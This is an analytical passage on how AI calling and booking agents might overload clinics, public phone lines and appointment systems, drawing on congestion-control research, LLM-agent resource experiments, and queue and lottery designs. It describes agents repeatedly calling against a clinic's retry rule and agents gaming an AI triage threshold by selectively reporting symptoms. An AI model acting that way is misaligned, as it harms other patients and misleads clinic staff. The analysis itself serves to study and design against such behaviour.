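Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated a link shared by three ordinary TCP senders and one sender that ignored congestion. The TCP senders slowed down when packets went missing, and the unresponsive sender took the capacity they gave up. When its packets reached a much slower link, most were dropped, so they had displaced useful traffic for no benefit. Persistent agents could similarly block useful calls to a hospital by filling its switchboard with calls to a department that has no appointments left.

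In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues studied a "TCP Game" in which every sender changes its own congestion control to get as much data through as possible. The equilibria were reasonably efficient with Reno, an older version of TCP, and routers that simply dropped packets when their queues filled up, but very inefficient with newer versions, such as those that use selective acknowledgement (SACK).

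The difference is probably due to how much a failed attempt delays the sender. A Reno sender that lost several packets at once often had to stop until its timer ran out, so sending aggressively could slow it down. With SACK, the receiver reports exactly which packets are missing, so the sender can replace them and carry on. A phone agent resembles the SACK sender because a busy tone barely delays it.

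Akella and colleagues also found that a simple check at the router, with no record of individual senders, could make the outcome efficient again even when senders act selfishly. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* likewise showed that the result of selfish behaviour depends heavily on how the network serves its queues.

Google's BBR shows that a sender can take an outsized share without anyone intending to cheat. Older programs such as Reno and CUBIC treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion, which makes them slow on long routes, according to Cardwell, a Google engineer who works on BBR. If 1% of packets are lost and a round trip takes a tenth of a second, they can sustain at most 3 megabits per second, however fast the link is. They also fill the queues on home connections, which can add seconds of delay. BBR instead estimates how fast the link can deliver data.

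Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling BBR's Interactions With Loss-Based Congestion Control*, examined how BBR shares a link with older programs such as CUBIC. A BBR sender took 40% of the link against one CUBIC sender, which is less than an equal share, but it also took 40% against many. If 16 CUBIC senders split the other 60% evenly, each gets less than 4%, so the BBR sender has more than ten times as much as any of them.

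APNIC's *Modelling BBR’s interactions with loss-based congestion control* (2020), a summary of the same research, explains that competition pushes BBR to its own cap on unacknowledged data, which then determines its share of the bandwidth. A test with one competitor would therefore have missed the problem. These results are for the first version of BBR, and *BBR’s Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) cautions that they may not all apply to later versions.

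In *Are We Heading Towards a BBR-Dominant Internet?*, Mishra and colleagues (2022) predicted that not every sender would adopt BBR, because its advantage shrinks as more senders use it. As a simplified example, suppose ten senders share a link and those using BBR always get 40% of it between them. A lone BBR sender gets 40%, and the others get under 7% each. Once four senders use BBR, everyone gets 10%. A fifth sender would get only 8% if it switched, so it has no reason to do so.

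That outcome is much milder than the clinic's because, in the network example, self-interest stops the aggressive program's spread before anyone is shut out. At the clinic, ringing again is worth at least 25 points however many others do it, and about 95 points when half of them do, so nothing stops it from spreading. A test of calling agents should therefore vary how many of them break the rule, because the gain to a single rule-breaker doesn't show how far rule-breaking would spread.

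### Why the Internet's rules held

For most of the Internet's history, slowing down during congestion was voluntary, and nearly all senders did it. Princeton CITP's *Congestion Control and the Tragedy of the Commons*, a 2003 blog post, calls this a mystery and finds none of the usual explanations adequate. Each explanation applies differently when the sender is an AI agent.

Default settings partly explain why people rarely tamper with congestion control. It is built into the operating system, and most people don't know it exists. One objection, raised in the blog post, is that somebody could have sold add-on software that cheats. But when someone downloads a file, the server at the other end controls the sending rate, so software on a home computer has limited influence over it. Opening more connections was easy, and many programs did it, so the defaults protected the rule on sending rates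 better than the rule on the number of connections.

An agent's defaults are much easier to change. A user can type "keep ringing until they give me something this week" without any technical knowledge, and may not realise that this breaks a rule. A vendor can still build a limit into the calling software that prevents a seventh call whatever the user types. This would work like an operating-system default, but only for that vendor's customers.

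Another explanation is that very few organisations wrote the software. Microsoft, which supplied most of it in 2003, benefited from an Internet that worked. With so few implementers, one company could also change a great deal at once. Google made BBR its default, and Ware and colleagues cite figures that put YouTube alone at more than 11% of Internet traffic.

Network engineers expect anyone who proposes a new algorithm to show that it shares capacity reasonably with those already in use, although *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests as inconsistent and inefficient. A handful of large companies also supply most of the well-known calling agents, so this explanation applies here better than the others do. But these companies compete on getting errands done, and a small firm can rent a model and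 build a persistent calling agent on it.

Perhaps few people cheated because they had too little to gain. Many transfers finish before the sending rules make much difference, and the Reno results suggest that aggressive senders were once hurt by their own packet losses. But the same analysis predicted serious waste with newer versions of TCP, and the Internet kept working as those versions spread. Small gains can't be the whole explanation unless the model overestimated the benefits of cheating. Small gains explain even less at a clinic, where a second call may get a patient seen this week instead of next month.

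The location of the bottleneck may also have helped. If the slowest part of a connection is a family's own broadband line, a download that takes more than its share mostly interrupts that family's video call. The people who would benefit from cheating are also harmed by it and can see the cause, whereas at the clinic almost all the harm falls on strangers.

According to the Princeton post, people probably weren't simply being altruistic. Most users never knew about the rule, so few of them can have been knowingly making a sacrifice.

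### How much of the delay a vendor bears

A vendor with many customers at the same clinic is in a position somewhat like the family's. An extra two-minute call from one of its agents delays each person in the clinic's queue by about 40 seconds, or 30 minutes in total if 45 people are waiting. If the vendor serves a share m of those people, its own customers wait about 30 × m of those minutes.

Suppose the extra call saves its user ten minutes but makes callers as a whole lose 30. A vendor with 2% of the callers should let its agent make the call, because its users gain ten minutes and lose only 36 seconds. A vendor with half the callers should not, because its users would gain ten minutes and lose 15. The gain equals the loss when the vendor's share of callers, m, is one-third.

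The larger the prize for ringing again, the larger a vendor has to be before it has reason to hold back. In the clinic's retry game, a vendor decides for all its agents at once. If everyone else's agents wait, the results are:

| Vendor's share of the 60 patients | Its requests settled by nine if its agents wait | If its agents ring again |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.25 | 3 |
| 20% | 9 | 12 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 30 |
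| 60% | 27 | 27 |
| 80% | 36 | 21 |
| 100% | 45 | 15 |

When the vendor serves 20% of the patients, repeat calls gain it three settled requests and lose everyone else nine. When it serves half, all its own patients get answered, and no other patient gets an answer in the first hour. Repeat calls harm the vendor's own customers on balance only when it serves more than 60%. The threshold is the same if everyone else's agents also call again.

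The relevant share is the vendor's share of callers at one clinic during one hour. This could exceed its national share, for example near a university where students all use the same agent. For now, few clinics are likely to have a vendor with close to one-third of callers, since only paying subscribers can use Muse to make calls. A monopoly would have the strongest reason for restraint, but it would bring back the concentrated control that Kapoor and colleagues want to avoid.

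Even a large vendor may underestimate the harm. Its agents wait on hold for its customers, so the customers are less likely to complain about a longer wait, and those who do will probably blame the clinic. The argument also assumes that a longer queue hurts the vendor, but a company that sells a way past the queue may benefit.

### enQ and the US tax office

Before AI agents could make phone calls, a Florida company called enQ used automated dialling to sell places in the phone queues of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It launched in 2016 and claimed to cut subscribers' hold time by up to 90%, according to Tax Notes' *Senators Say Pay Option May Be Worsening IRS Phone Service*. The Los Angeles Times' *The IRS can't handle taxpayers' calls* (2021) reports that enQ filled the switchboard with its own calls and sold the places near the front to accountants and tax preparers. When a customer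 dialled in, enQ swapped them into a call that had already been waiting.

Each place enQ held made the wait longer for people who called the IRS themselves. Longer waits made enQ's service more attractive, because a place near the front was worth more. So enQ had a financial reason to welcome congestion, unlike a vendor whose customers wait in the same queue as everyone else.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2022), an independent office within the IRS, criticised this "cottage industry" in its annual report to Congress. It argued that automated dialling put more strain on the lines and gave paying customers an unfair advantage in using a free public service. One such firm charged up to $1,000 a month, according to the Service's blog post *Hello, Is Anyone There?*

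Many of enQ's customers were tax professionals, who have their own IRS phone line, the Practitioner Priority Service. The annual report gives these figures for it:

| Fiscal year | Call attempts, millions | Calls answered by staff, millions | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 72% |
| 2019 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 61% |
| 2020 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 39% |
| 2021 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 24% |

Attempts tripled in three years, while the number of answered calls hardly changed. The diallers may not be to blame, because attempts rose just as steeply across all IRS lines, growing 2.8-fold overall and 2.7-fold on the priority line between 2019 and 2021. The pandemic, new relief payments and late refunds gave millions of people a reason to call, and the totals don't show how much enQ added.

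The IRS was caught in a loop like the clinic's. The employees who answered the phones also processed paperwork. As calls increased, they had less time for tax returns, and people whose returns were delayed called to ask about them. Even a modest number of extra calls could therefore do harm beyond the time it took to answer them.

In 2022 the IRS added a speech test to the priority line to stop automated callers. The company then suspended its service to several lines, according to Accounting Today's *IRS aims to eliminate 'line-cutting' on Practitioner Priority Service*. Honest callers had to pass the test too. In Accounting Today's *Tax pros blast IRS's 'nearly nonexistent' priority phone service*, an Arizona tax adviser describes passing it three times in one day and being told each time that call volume was too high. A speech test would also do little to stop today's agents, which can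 hold a conversation.

Later figures suggest that shorter waits can also remove the temptation to pay to skip the line. Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog, reproduces data that the Taxpayer Advocate released in June 2024, when the priority line was answering 85% of calls after an average wait of two minutes. Few people would pay to skip a wait that short. The speech test may have contributed to the improvement, but so may better staffing and the end of the pandemic. The extra capacity also left some employees idle at quieter times, because the IRS staffed its main phone lines for the busiest periods.

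### Whether loyalty requires cheating

The payoff table covers only one hour, and the patient will probably need the clinic again. A user-loyal agent may therefore not serve the patient best by ringing again, even though that seems to have the higher payoff in the table.

Suppose the clinic notices a forbidden call with probability q, and then leaves that patient's next k requests until after nine o'clock. If everyone else's agents wait, an agent that cheats gains 25 points now and, if caught, loses 75 points on each delayed request. On average, it gains overall only if 25 is more than 75 × q × k, which means q × k must be less than one-third. If the penalty covers three requests, waiting is the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds about 11%.

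A clinic should not make a sick patient wait because of what their agent did. It could more reasonably refuse further calls from the agent and ask the patient to phone the clinic themselves. The patient would then lose the convenience they were paying for. If the clinic can't tell one customer's agent from another's, it may block all the vendor's agents, so the other customers would lose access because one user wanted their agent to keep calling. The vendor then has a reason to refuse that user's demand, even if few of its customers use that clinic.

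Repeated dealings restrain an agent less when the other side can't recognise it or when the user will never come back. A household that needs a plumber once in five years loses little if its agent annoys eleven of them. An agent that rings from a new number each time can avoid being linked to its past behaviour. In such cases, an agent that considers only its user's advantage will break a rule that nobody enforces.

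But loyalty need not be that narrow. Many people who could push to the front of a queue choose not to, and an agent that pushes for them misrepresents them. Kapoor and colleagues model a loyal agent on a lawyer, who can fight hard for a client while still meeting the court's filing rules. But courts can punish lawyers who break those rules. Without similar enforcement, an agent that waits its turn among agents that don't may get nothing for its patient. It should at least tell the patient that waiting is delaying them, and let them decide whether to ring the clinic themselves or look for another one.

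### What AI agents did in experiments

The best-known experiment on agents competing for limited capacity uses the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language-model agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve one or two of them. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. Each agent received the capacity, the group size and the turnout from the last five to ten rounds, but could not communicate with the others.

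Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agents in all. When four agents competed for a resource that could serve two, the larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents tossing coins would overload it in 31.25%. The larger models were GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

More capable agents therefore raised the overload rate, but model size may not be the cause. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in the method of adding randomness. They report no confidence intervals for the comparison.

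The personality results are more direct evidence on whether a user can change an agent's behaviour with a sentence. Each agent had a description of at most a few short sentences. In groups of three with room for one, agents described as cautious caused overload in 25% of rounds, those told to expect past patterns to repeat in 81%, and optimists in 89%. The optimists' description made them expect an uncrowded bar but didn't tell them to break a rule.

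Of the 154 agents, 38 were cautious and rarely made requests. Their longest spells without success averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. A user whose agent behaved like this would have good reason to tell it to be pushier.

Similar reasoning may explain some of the overload. Mori and Johnson show that if N agents each make a request with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

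N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

Suppose each of 60 agents has a one-in-eight chance of ringing the clinic in a given ten minutes. The average is 7.5 calls, exactly what three receptionists can handle. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation is about 2.6 calls. A correlation of only 0.1 between their choices raises it to 6.7, so the line would often be overloaded or nearly idle.

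*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a follow-up with seven agents that ran on much smaller models. Mixing different models and letting them learn made overload more common than it was under simple random choice when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, but less common when it could serve more than half.

Johnson also reports that some agents "profit" while the system fails. With room for only one agent, the most successful group won 84% of the time even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. But the game counts staying away from an overloaded resource as a win, whereas a patient who gives up on an overloaded clinic gets no care. Since only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, at least about nine in ten of the group's wins must have come from staying away.

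In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Nine agents each had one job to finish and a last chance to send it to one of two servers. Server A could take six jobs and server B could take two. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and every agent saw a record of a successful request there.

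Four of the five models sent almost every job to A, which left B idle and got about six jobs done. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller server, and completed fewer than five jobs on average. If each agent had chosen A at random with a probability of about 74%, the average would have been 7.4 jobs. Crowding into A was a poor choice even for a selfish agent, because with eight others there it had a two-in-three chance of success at A and was certain to succeed at B.

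Ezaki and colleagues improved the results by giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it. Sol's average rose from 6 jobs to 7.25, and Gemini's from about 5 to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number did not help Sol and hardly helped Gemini. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A every time. If sixty agents are all told that a clinic has opened a second phone line, they may all move to it at once without breaking any rule. A vendor that wants its agents to spread out should make the random choice in ordinary code instead of relying on the model.

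*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) comes closer to the clinic's conflict between individual and shared interests. In it, four language-model agents managed households that produce surplus electricity by day and need power at night. Each agent had instructions to keep its own service running but none to protect their shared reserve. The agents drew too much from the reserve and so failed to keep their own services running.

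Agents used shared capacity badly in all four experiments, but none of the experiments gave them a retry rule to obey or break. A direct test could use the clinic's game, with 60 agents, simulated receptionists and a greeting that asks callers to leave one request and wait. Some users would tell their agents to follow the clinic's instructions, some would ask for the earliest possible appointment, and others would tell their agents to keep trying no matter what the clinic says. The test should use the products people buy, because a vendor's built-in call limit may override all three instructions.

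The researchers would then raise the number of agents with the pushiest instruction from one to 60 in steps, and record how long each patient waited and how many requests the clinic settled. They should run the series twice, once with receptionists who favour recent callers and once with receptionists who work strictly in order. If pushy agents gain only in the first series, the clinic can remove the incentive by changing how it handles requests. If pushy agents gain in both, they have some other advantage, such as reaching cancelled appointments first.

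## Designing queues and booking systems that give cheats no advantage

The clinic can remove some of these advantages now by changing how its queue treats a second call. The aim is isolation, which means that one sender's behaviour cannot reduce another sender's share. The clinic then doesn't need to know which agents are polite, because being pushy doesn't get an agent a larger share.

In *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, published a year after he described congestion collapse, Nagle (1985) argued for changing the rules of the network so that each sender's best strategy would also suit everyone else. He thought that agreements to behave well would break down as groups grew, and that orders from an authority would fail where good behaviour was hard to define. One of his examples was a device that rapidly redialled failed phone calls. Brazil had banned such devices because they strained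 the telephone system.

### Why a longer list doesn't help

Storing every request may not help a channel owner who is losing some of them. Nagle showed that even unlimited memory would not fix an overloaded network. Packets carried a time limit, typically 15 seconds, after which the network discarded them. If packets arrive at a junction faster than they leave, the queue grows until the wait is almost as long as the limit. The junction then forwards packets that have almost no time left, and they expire at the next junction. If every junction serves packets in order of arrival, an overloaded network eventually delivers nothing.

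The same could happen with a callback list that has no limit. Suppose patients need to see a doctor within five working days, and requests arrive faster than the receptionists can call back. The wait grows to almost five days. The receptionists skip anyone whose five days have passed and reach the others with an hour left, but the doctors' next free appointment is the following morning. The receptionists work all week, yet nobody on the list sees a doctor in time. The clinic should close the list before the wait gets that long and tell callers when it will reopen.

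### Fair queueing

When a junction serves packets in order of arrival, whoever sends the most packets gets the largest share of its capacity. Nagle proposed giving each sender a separate queue. The junction takes one packet from each queue in turn and skips the empty ones. If memory runs out, the junction drops the last packet in the longest queue.

Suppose three care homes of the same size use agents to request callbacks from a clinic that has time for 12 callbacks each morning. Each home usually makes six requests, and unanswered ones lapse at noon. One day, home A's agent sends 18.

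| | Home A | Home B | Home C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual requests | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Usual callbacks, under either rule | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Requests when A triples | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Callbacks in order of arrival (average) | 7.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Callbacks when homes take turns | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the homes take turns, A's extra requests only wait behind A's other requests. They may hurt A, since any duplicate that reaches the front uses up one of A's four callbacks. A's agent would do better to send its most important request first and always have the next one ready.

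Taking turns is still unfair if some requests take longer than others. If A's calls last eight minutes and B's last four, A gets twice as much staff time. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, solved this by imagining a junction that sends one bit from each queue in turn. A real junction can't split packets that way, but it can calculate when each packet would have finished and send the packets in that order. The finishing number of a sender's i-th packet is

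F(i) = max(F(i − 1), R) + P(i)

where P(i) is the packet's length and R is the number of rounds the imaginary junction has completed when the packet arrives.

If homes A and B both leave several requests at nine o'clock, when R is 0, A's finishing numbers are 8, 16 and 24, and B's are 4, 8, 12 and 16. B therefore gets two calls for each of A's, and after 32 minutes both homes have had 16 minutes. The "max" stops a home that has been quiet all week from saving up unused turns and taking over the line on Friday. The clinic can't know a call's length in advance, but it can add the minutes to the home's total afterwards.

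Fair queueing also helps people who call rarely. In one example Demers and colleagues analysed, three large file transfers kept 15 packets in the queue. An occasional sender's packet waited about 14.5 packet-times when the junction served packets in order of arrival, but only 1.5 under fair queueing. If the packets were four-minute calls to one receptionist, those waits would be 58 minutes and six minutes.

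Demers and colleagues also simulated a sender that ignored congestion and sent data at twice the speed of the link. When the junction served packets in order of arrival, this sender almost completely shut out the other two. Under fair queueing, the other two got their fair shares, and the sender that ignored congestion got much less than a fair share because the junction also counted the packets it dropped against that sender's share.

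But fair queueing didn't stop senders from wasting their own shares. In another simulation, senders with crude retry rules kept resending packets, and useful throughput was 12% below the best possible. Demers and colleagues concluded that networks also need senders to slow down sensibly. The care homes' agents would still need sensible retry rules, or the clinic would have to remove their duplicate requests.

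Fair queueing also needs a reliable way to tell senders apart. Nagle warned that a malicious computer could use many false addresses to get many shares. A home with more residents should probably get more turns. Demers and colleagues showed how to give some senders more weight than others, but called the politics of setting those weights the "truly vexing problem".

### Refusing some requests early

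Random early detection (RED), which Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson introduced in 1993, warns senders before a queue is full. The router keeps a running average of the queue's length, q. It drops nothing while q is below a lower threshold and everything that arrives while q is above an upper one. Between the two, it drops packets at random with a probability of about

p_max · (q − q_min) / (q_max − q_min)

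Suppose a clinic sets the thresholds at 20 and 60 open requests and p_max at 20%. It would turn away 5% of new requests when the average is 30, and 15% when it is 50.

Random refusals reach agents at different times, so the agents don't all back off and return together. Agents that send more also get more refusals, even though the clinic keeps no record of who sent what. But RED doesn't protect light senders from heavy ones. If the clinic turns away 15% of all requests, home A still has three times as many requests on the list as home B. Demers and colleagues similarly criticized an older rule that dropped packets at random once memory was full.

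RED therefore works best as a warning to agents that will respond by slowing down. A clinic could use it for routine requests and give each agent it refuses a time to try again, but should not use it for medical problems that nobody has assessed.

### A share that doesn't depend on the agent

In *Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues argue that a sender's throughput should not depend on which congestion-control program it uses. Fair queueing achieves this, but they object, as Briscoe did, that it divides capacity among flows rather than among the customers who pay for the network.

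Their alternative gives customers who pay more a larger share during congestion, and adjusts the shares as traffic passes from one provider to the next. Each customer decides how to divide their share among their own applications. Brown and colleagues tested the scheme on 18,723 randomly generated networks. In 95% of them, no sender could gain by switching programs, and in the rest the average gain was 0.011%. They also tested 2,897 networks based on real Internet data, and no sender could gain in any of them.

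Payment would be a poor basis for shares at a public clinic, but the clinic could use the same test of independence. If patients get appointments sooner when they switch from one vendor's agent to another's, or from phoning themselves to using an agent, the clinic's system has not isolated them from each other. Patients, like customers, should also be able to divide their own shares, so that a parent with three sick children can choose which child to discuss first.

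### One place for each patient

If the clinic gives each patient one place, in order of arrival, nobody in the retry game gains by ringing again. But a receptionist who answers a second call still spends two minutes on it. The clinic therefore needs to recognise repeat callers before they reach a person, for example with an automated greeting where callers enter a reference number and hear the patient's place in the queue.

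Merging duplicates this way can also lose information. Suppose a patient asks for blood test results on Monday and writes on Tuesday that their arm is swollen where the needle went in. Software that treats every message about "the blood test" as one matter could hide the second message behind the first. The clinic can reduce this risk by keeping the full text of both messages, telling the patient that it has combined them, and letting the patient separate them. The software should merge messages only when the match is clear, because a false merge can delay treatment, while a missed duplicate usually takes up only a couple of minutes of staff time.

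A callback lets a patient keep their place without staying on the line. It gives people who ring for themselves much of the convenience of an agent that waits on hold. It would also have made enQ's business harder, because a place that belongs to a named taxpayer is useless to anyone else. The main drawback is missed calls. If three in ten patients miss the first callback and answer the second, and each missed call takes a minute, the receptionists can settle about 42 matters an hour instead of 45. A text message with an approximate time would probably reduce missed calls.

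A status page can prevent most of the calls made only to check on progress. If agents can read the page and it replaces four of every five status calls about a matter, the clinic can settle 30 matters an hour instead of about 13. Its list would grow out of control at 200 open requests instead of 40, because status calls would be a fifth as frequent. The page must be accurate, though, because agents will start ringing again if "being reviewed" stays on the screen for a week. People without internet access need an automated phone line that gives the same information.

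All of these designs depend on knowing who the patient is. A strict identity check would exclude people who have lost their documents or never had any, and some of them may need the clinic most. Staff could give these patients a number at their first visit, with a nurse or a charity vouching for them if necessary. A few people might get two numbers, but that matters much less than turning away someone who is ill.

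### Why booking pages reward speed

A first-come, first-served booking page gives appointments to whoever clicks fastest. Suppose a clinic releases 20 appointments at eight o'clock and 60 patients want one. If 20 of them have agents that can book in a second, the other 40 have no chance, even if everyone follows the rules and applies only once.

Resellers, or scalpers, have exploited booking systems at public offices in several countries. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) reports that people paid up to $500 for a free appointment at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. The consulates found that new appointments were taken almost at once, yet many of the people who booked them never came.

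Identity checks didn't stop this, because a scalper could book appointments under false names and find customers later. To complete a sale, the scalper cancelled the appointment and rebooked it in the customer's name before anyone else could take it. Unsold appointments went to waste.

In Hakimov and colleagues' model, a scalper pays a fixed cost to enter the market and sets a price. Each person then decides whether to pay the scalper or apply directly. If the office serves applicants in order of arrival, the scalper takes every appointment, so only people willing to pay can get one. Even if the office prevented rebooking, people might still give the scalper their names in advance because they could not beat the scalper's software.

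Releasing appointments at unpredictable times increases the advantage of booking software, because it can check the page all day. Holding cancelled appointments back for a while doesn't help, since the software will still be first when they reappear.

### Drawing lots

Hakimov and colleagues propose collecting applications over a set period, such as a day, then drawing lots if there are too many. Each identity gets one entry, and any cancelled appointment goes into the next draw.

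Suppose five people want four appointments. Each has an 80% chance in the draw, whether they apply directly or pay a scalper to enter their name. If the scalper adds 15 false names, the chance falls to 20% for everyone, including the scalper's customers. The scalper also can't sell an appointment won under a false name, because cancelling it would put it into the next draw. Hakimov and colleagues found a second equilibrium, in which the scalper threatens to flood the draw with false names unless somebody pays. This is profitable only if a single sale can cover the cost of entering the market, which they considered unrealistic.

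To test the theory, they recruited 240 people in Berlin and divided them into 40 groups, each with one scalper, five applicants and four appointments. In half the rounds, only three of the applicants took part. Each group played 40 rounds and experienced both systems twice. The table gives the share of scalpers who entered the market the second time:

| Applicants for four appointments | Order of arrival | Lottery |
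|---|---|---|
| Five | 79% | 20.5% |
| Three | 47% | 7.5% |

Scalpers made money on average only when appointments were scarce and were given out in order of arrival. Even then they earned 22.8 points a round, far below the 70 that the theory predicted, partly because some applicants refused to buy even when buying would have left them better off. Every group used the order-of-arrival system before the lottery. It seems unlikely that the scalpers had lost interest by the time they reached the lottery, because most of them came back when the order-of-arrival system returned.

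The experiment tested scalpers, but a lottery also removes the advantage of having a fast agent that serves only its own user. A user whose agent applies a second after the draw opens has the same chance as someone who applies in the evening after work.

However, agents make it easy to enter draws for appointments that people hardly want. If an office offers 100 appointments a week, each person has a 67% chance when there are 150 entries, but only a 25% chance when there are 400. With 400 entries every week, about one person in ten would still have no appointment after eight draws. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving people more lottery tickets the longer they have waited. That would help the unlucky, but it would also reward agents that enter early for people who might need an appointment later.

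In *Allocation of online appointments*, Hagenbach and Kübler (2021) consider how a lottery could assign appointments to foreigners in France who need residence permits. They suggest collecting applications for about a week, which gives people time to apply without making them wait too long for an answer. Applicants could rank the available times, and a computer would draw their names in random order and give each person their highest-ranked time still free.

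The system would also give applicants proof that they had tried to get an appointment. Some people in France have had to ask a court for one, and to succeed they had to show that they had tried for weeks to book online. Hagenbach and Kübler warn, however, that officials could use the list of applications to sort people before the draw.

A lottery needs an identity check at the appointment, but not when people apply. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that this method is unlikely to work for concerts and sports events, where checking everyone's identity is too much trouble. At an office that issues identity documents, the check can also exclude people who don't have any yet, unless the staff accept some other proof. Anyone who wanted only to disrupt the system could still enter thousands of false names and leave the appointments empty.

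A waiting list would also stop scalpers from swapping names, and it suits a clinic that knows its patients. Hakimov and colleagues point out that people may join such lists long before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat had reached 20 years, parents put newborn children on the list. Urgent appointments should stay outside any list or draw.

### Driving tests in Britain

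Learner drivers in Britain have had to wait months for a test, and businesses have used bots to book places and resell them. In 2026 the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, changed its booking rules in three stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 March | A learner can change a booking twice, instead of six times |
| 12 May | Only the learner can lawfully book or manage a test |
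| 9 June | A learner can move a test only to one of the three nearest centres |

The first change appears in the official guidance, *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, and the others in DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service*. The May rule also covers services that look for cancelled tests for learners. According to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services*, learners should now pay only the official fee of £62 on weekdays, or £75 in the evening, at weekends and on bank holidays.

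Waits had dropped from a maximum of 24 weeks to below 20 by October (Jervis, 2026, *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*). The new rules may have helped, but so did the more than 158,000 extra tests that DVSA delivered between June 2025 and March 2026, before most of the rules took effect. Those tests amount to almost four weeks' work at the recent rate of about 2.16 million a year, so they could explain much of the improvement. Progress was also uneven. In a post titled *Driving Test Backlogs*, Edinburgh MP Arthur (2026) reports no significant improvement over the previous year at the Currie test centre.

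The reforms make bookings harder to trade, but they don't appear to have removed the advantage of booking quickly. In November 2026, DVSA was promoting guidance on its *Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency* page about when new appointments are released and when to search for earlier ones, which learners would not need under a lottery.

The May rule also leaves it unclear whether learners may use user-loyal agents to book. Learners must tick a box to declare that they are booking only their own test. An agent working in a learner's own browser could tick that box, and DVSA might struggle to tell it from the learner. If the rule forbids such agents, they can't help learners who find the website difficult, though DVSA says those who can't book online can still get support.

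If DVSA allocated tests by lottery, it wouldn't need to know who had filled in the form, because a fast agent would have no advantage. But a weekly draw would be too slow for a test that someone cancels the day before. The Leamington Observer's *More Than 64,500 Driving Test Appointments Missed* (2026) shows that about 3% of a year's tests already go unused. DVSA could hold a draw every hour or two for last-minute places among learners who have said they can come at short notice.

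### Limits on applications and signals of interest

Lotteries work when any applicant can take any place, but an employer or a plumber needs a good match. Suppose 100 people each apply for all 20 vacancies in a town. At 12 minutes per application, the employers spend 400 hours reading. If each person can apply for only five vacancies, the employers spend 100 hours and can still fill all 20 jobs.

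*Managing Congestion in Matching Markets*, by Nick Arnosti, Ramesh Johari and Yash Kanoria, models a market in which it takes effort to apply for jobs and to assess applicants. Applicants can waste effort on applications that employers never read, and employers can waste it on assessing candidates who have already taken a job. When applying takes little effort, people send more applications than is good for them as a group. Arnosti and his colleagues found that limiting the number of applications can leave one or both sides better off.

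A limit on applications is hardest on people whom employers often reject. Someone with a 5% chance at each job has an 87% chance of at least one offer after 40 applications, but only a 40% chance after ten. Their chance at each job should improve when everyone else applies less, but perhaps not enough to make up the difference. A limit also works poorly if each website sets its own, because an agent can apply through several.

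A less restrictive option is to let people apply widely but show special interest in only a few places. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each new economist on the job market send a signal of interest to up to two employers. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010) estimated that a signal raised the chance of an interview by about seven percentage points. Candidates chose where to send their signals, so part of that difference could reflect how well they already suited those employers.

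An agent can write an enthusiastic letter to every employer, so employers learn little from enthusiasm alone. They learn more from a signal, because an agent that sends it to one employer can't send it to another. The household's agent could similarly mark one plumber as its first choice. The platform would have to count the signals, or agents would mark all twelve plumbers.

### Answering agents with agents

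Channel owners can also use AI to answer requests. The DVLA, Britain's driver licensing agency, plans to use it as part of an effort to improve customer service (Robinson, 2026, *DVLA admits not meeting expectations and turns to AI for help*).

The savings could be large. Suppose 90 patients contact the clinic in an hour and the receptionists can settle 45 of their requests. An AI system settles the simplest 54 (60%) and passes on the other 36. These take longer, perhaps five and a half minutes each instead of the usual four, so the receptionists can settle about 33 of them. Together they settle about 87 requests an hour, almost twice the original 45. Cutting staff on the assumption that the remaining requests take four minutes each would still be a mistake.

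As more requests stop at the AI system, agents have more reason to compete for access to a person. Suppose nine of the 90 patients have an urgent problem, and the system sends eight of them to a nurse, along with four others. If agents learn which descriptions of symptoms get a patient through, the nurse might receive 27 non-urgent cases instead of four. Fewer than a quarter of the nurse's cases would then be urgent. An agent could get a non-urgent patient through without lying, by mentioning every symptom that might matter and leaving out reassuring details.

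Whoever sets the system's threshold then has much of the power that used to belong to the receptionists. A clinic under pressure may set it so high that few patients reach a nurse, and its staff may never hear about the people it turned away. To check for this, a nurse could review a random one in 20 of the requests that the AI system settled. That would be about three requests an hour, or roughly 15 minutes of work per hour at five minutes each. The system should also keep one record per matter, so that an agent can add new facts but can't get a fresh assessment by rewording the same ones.

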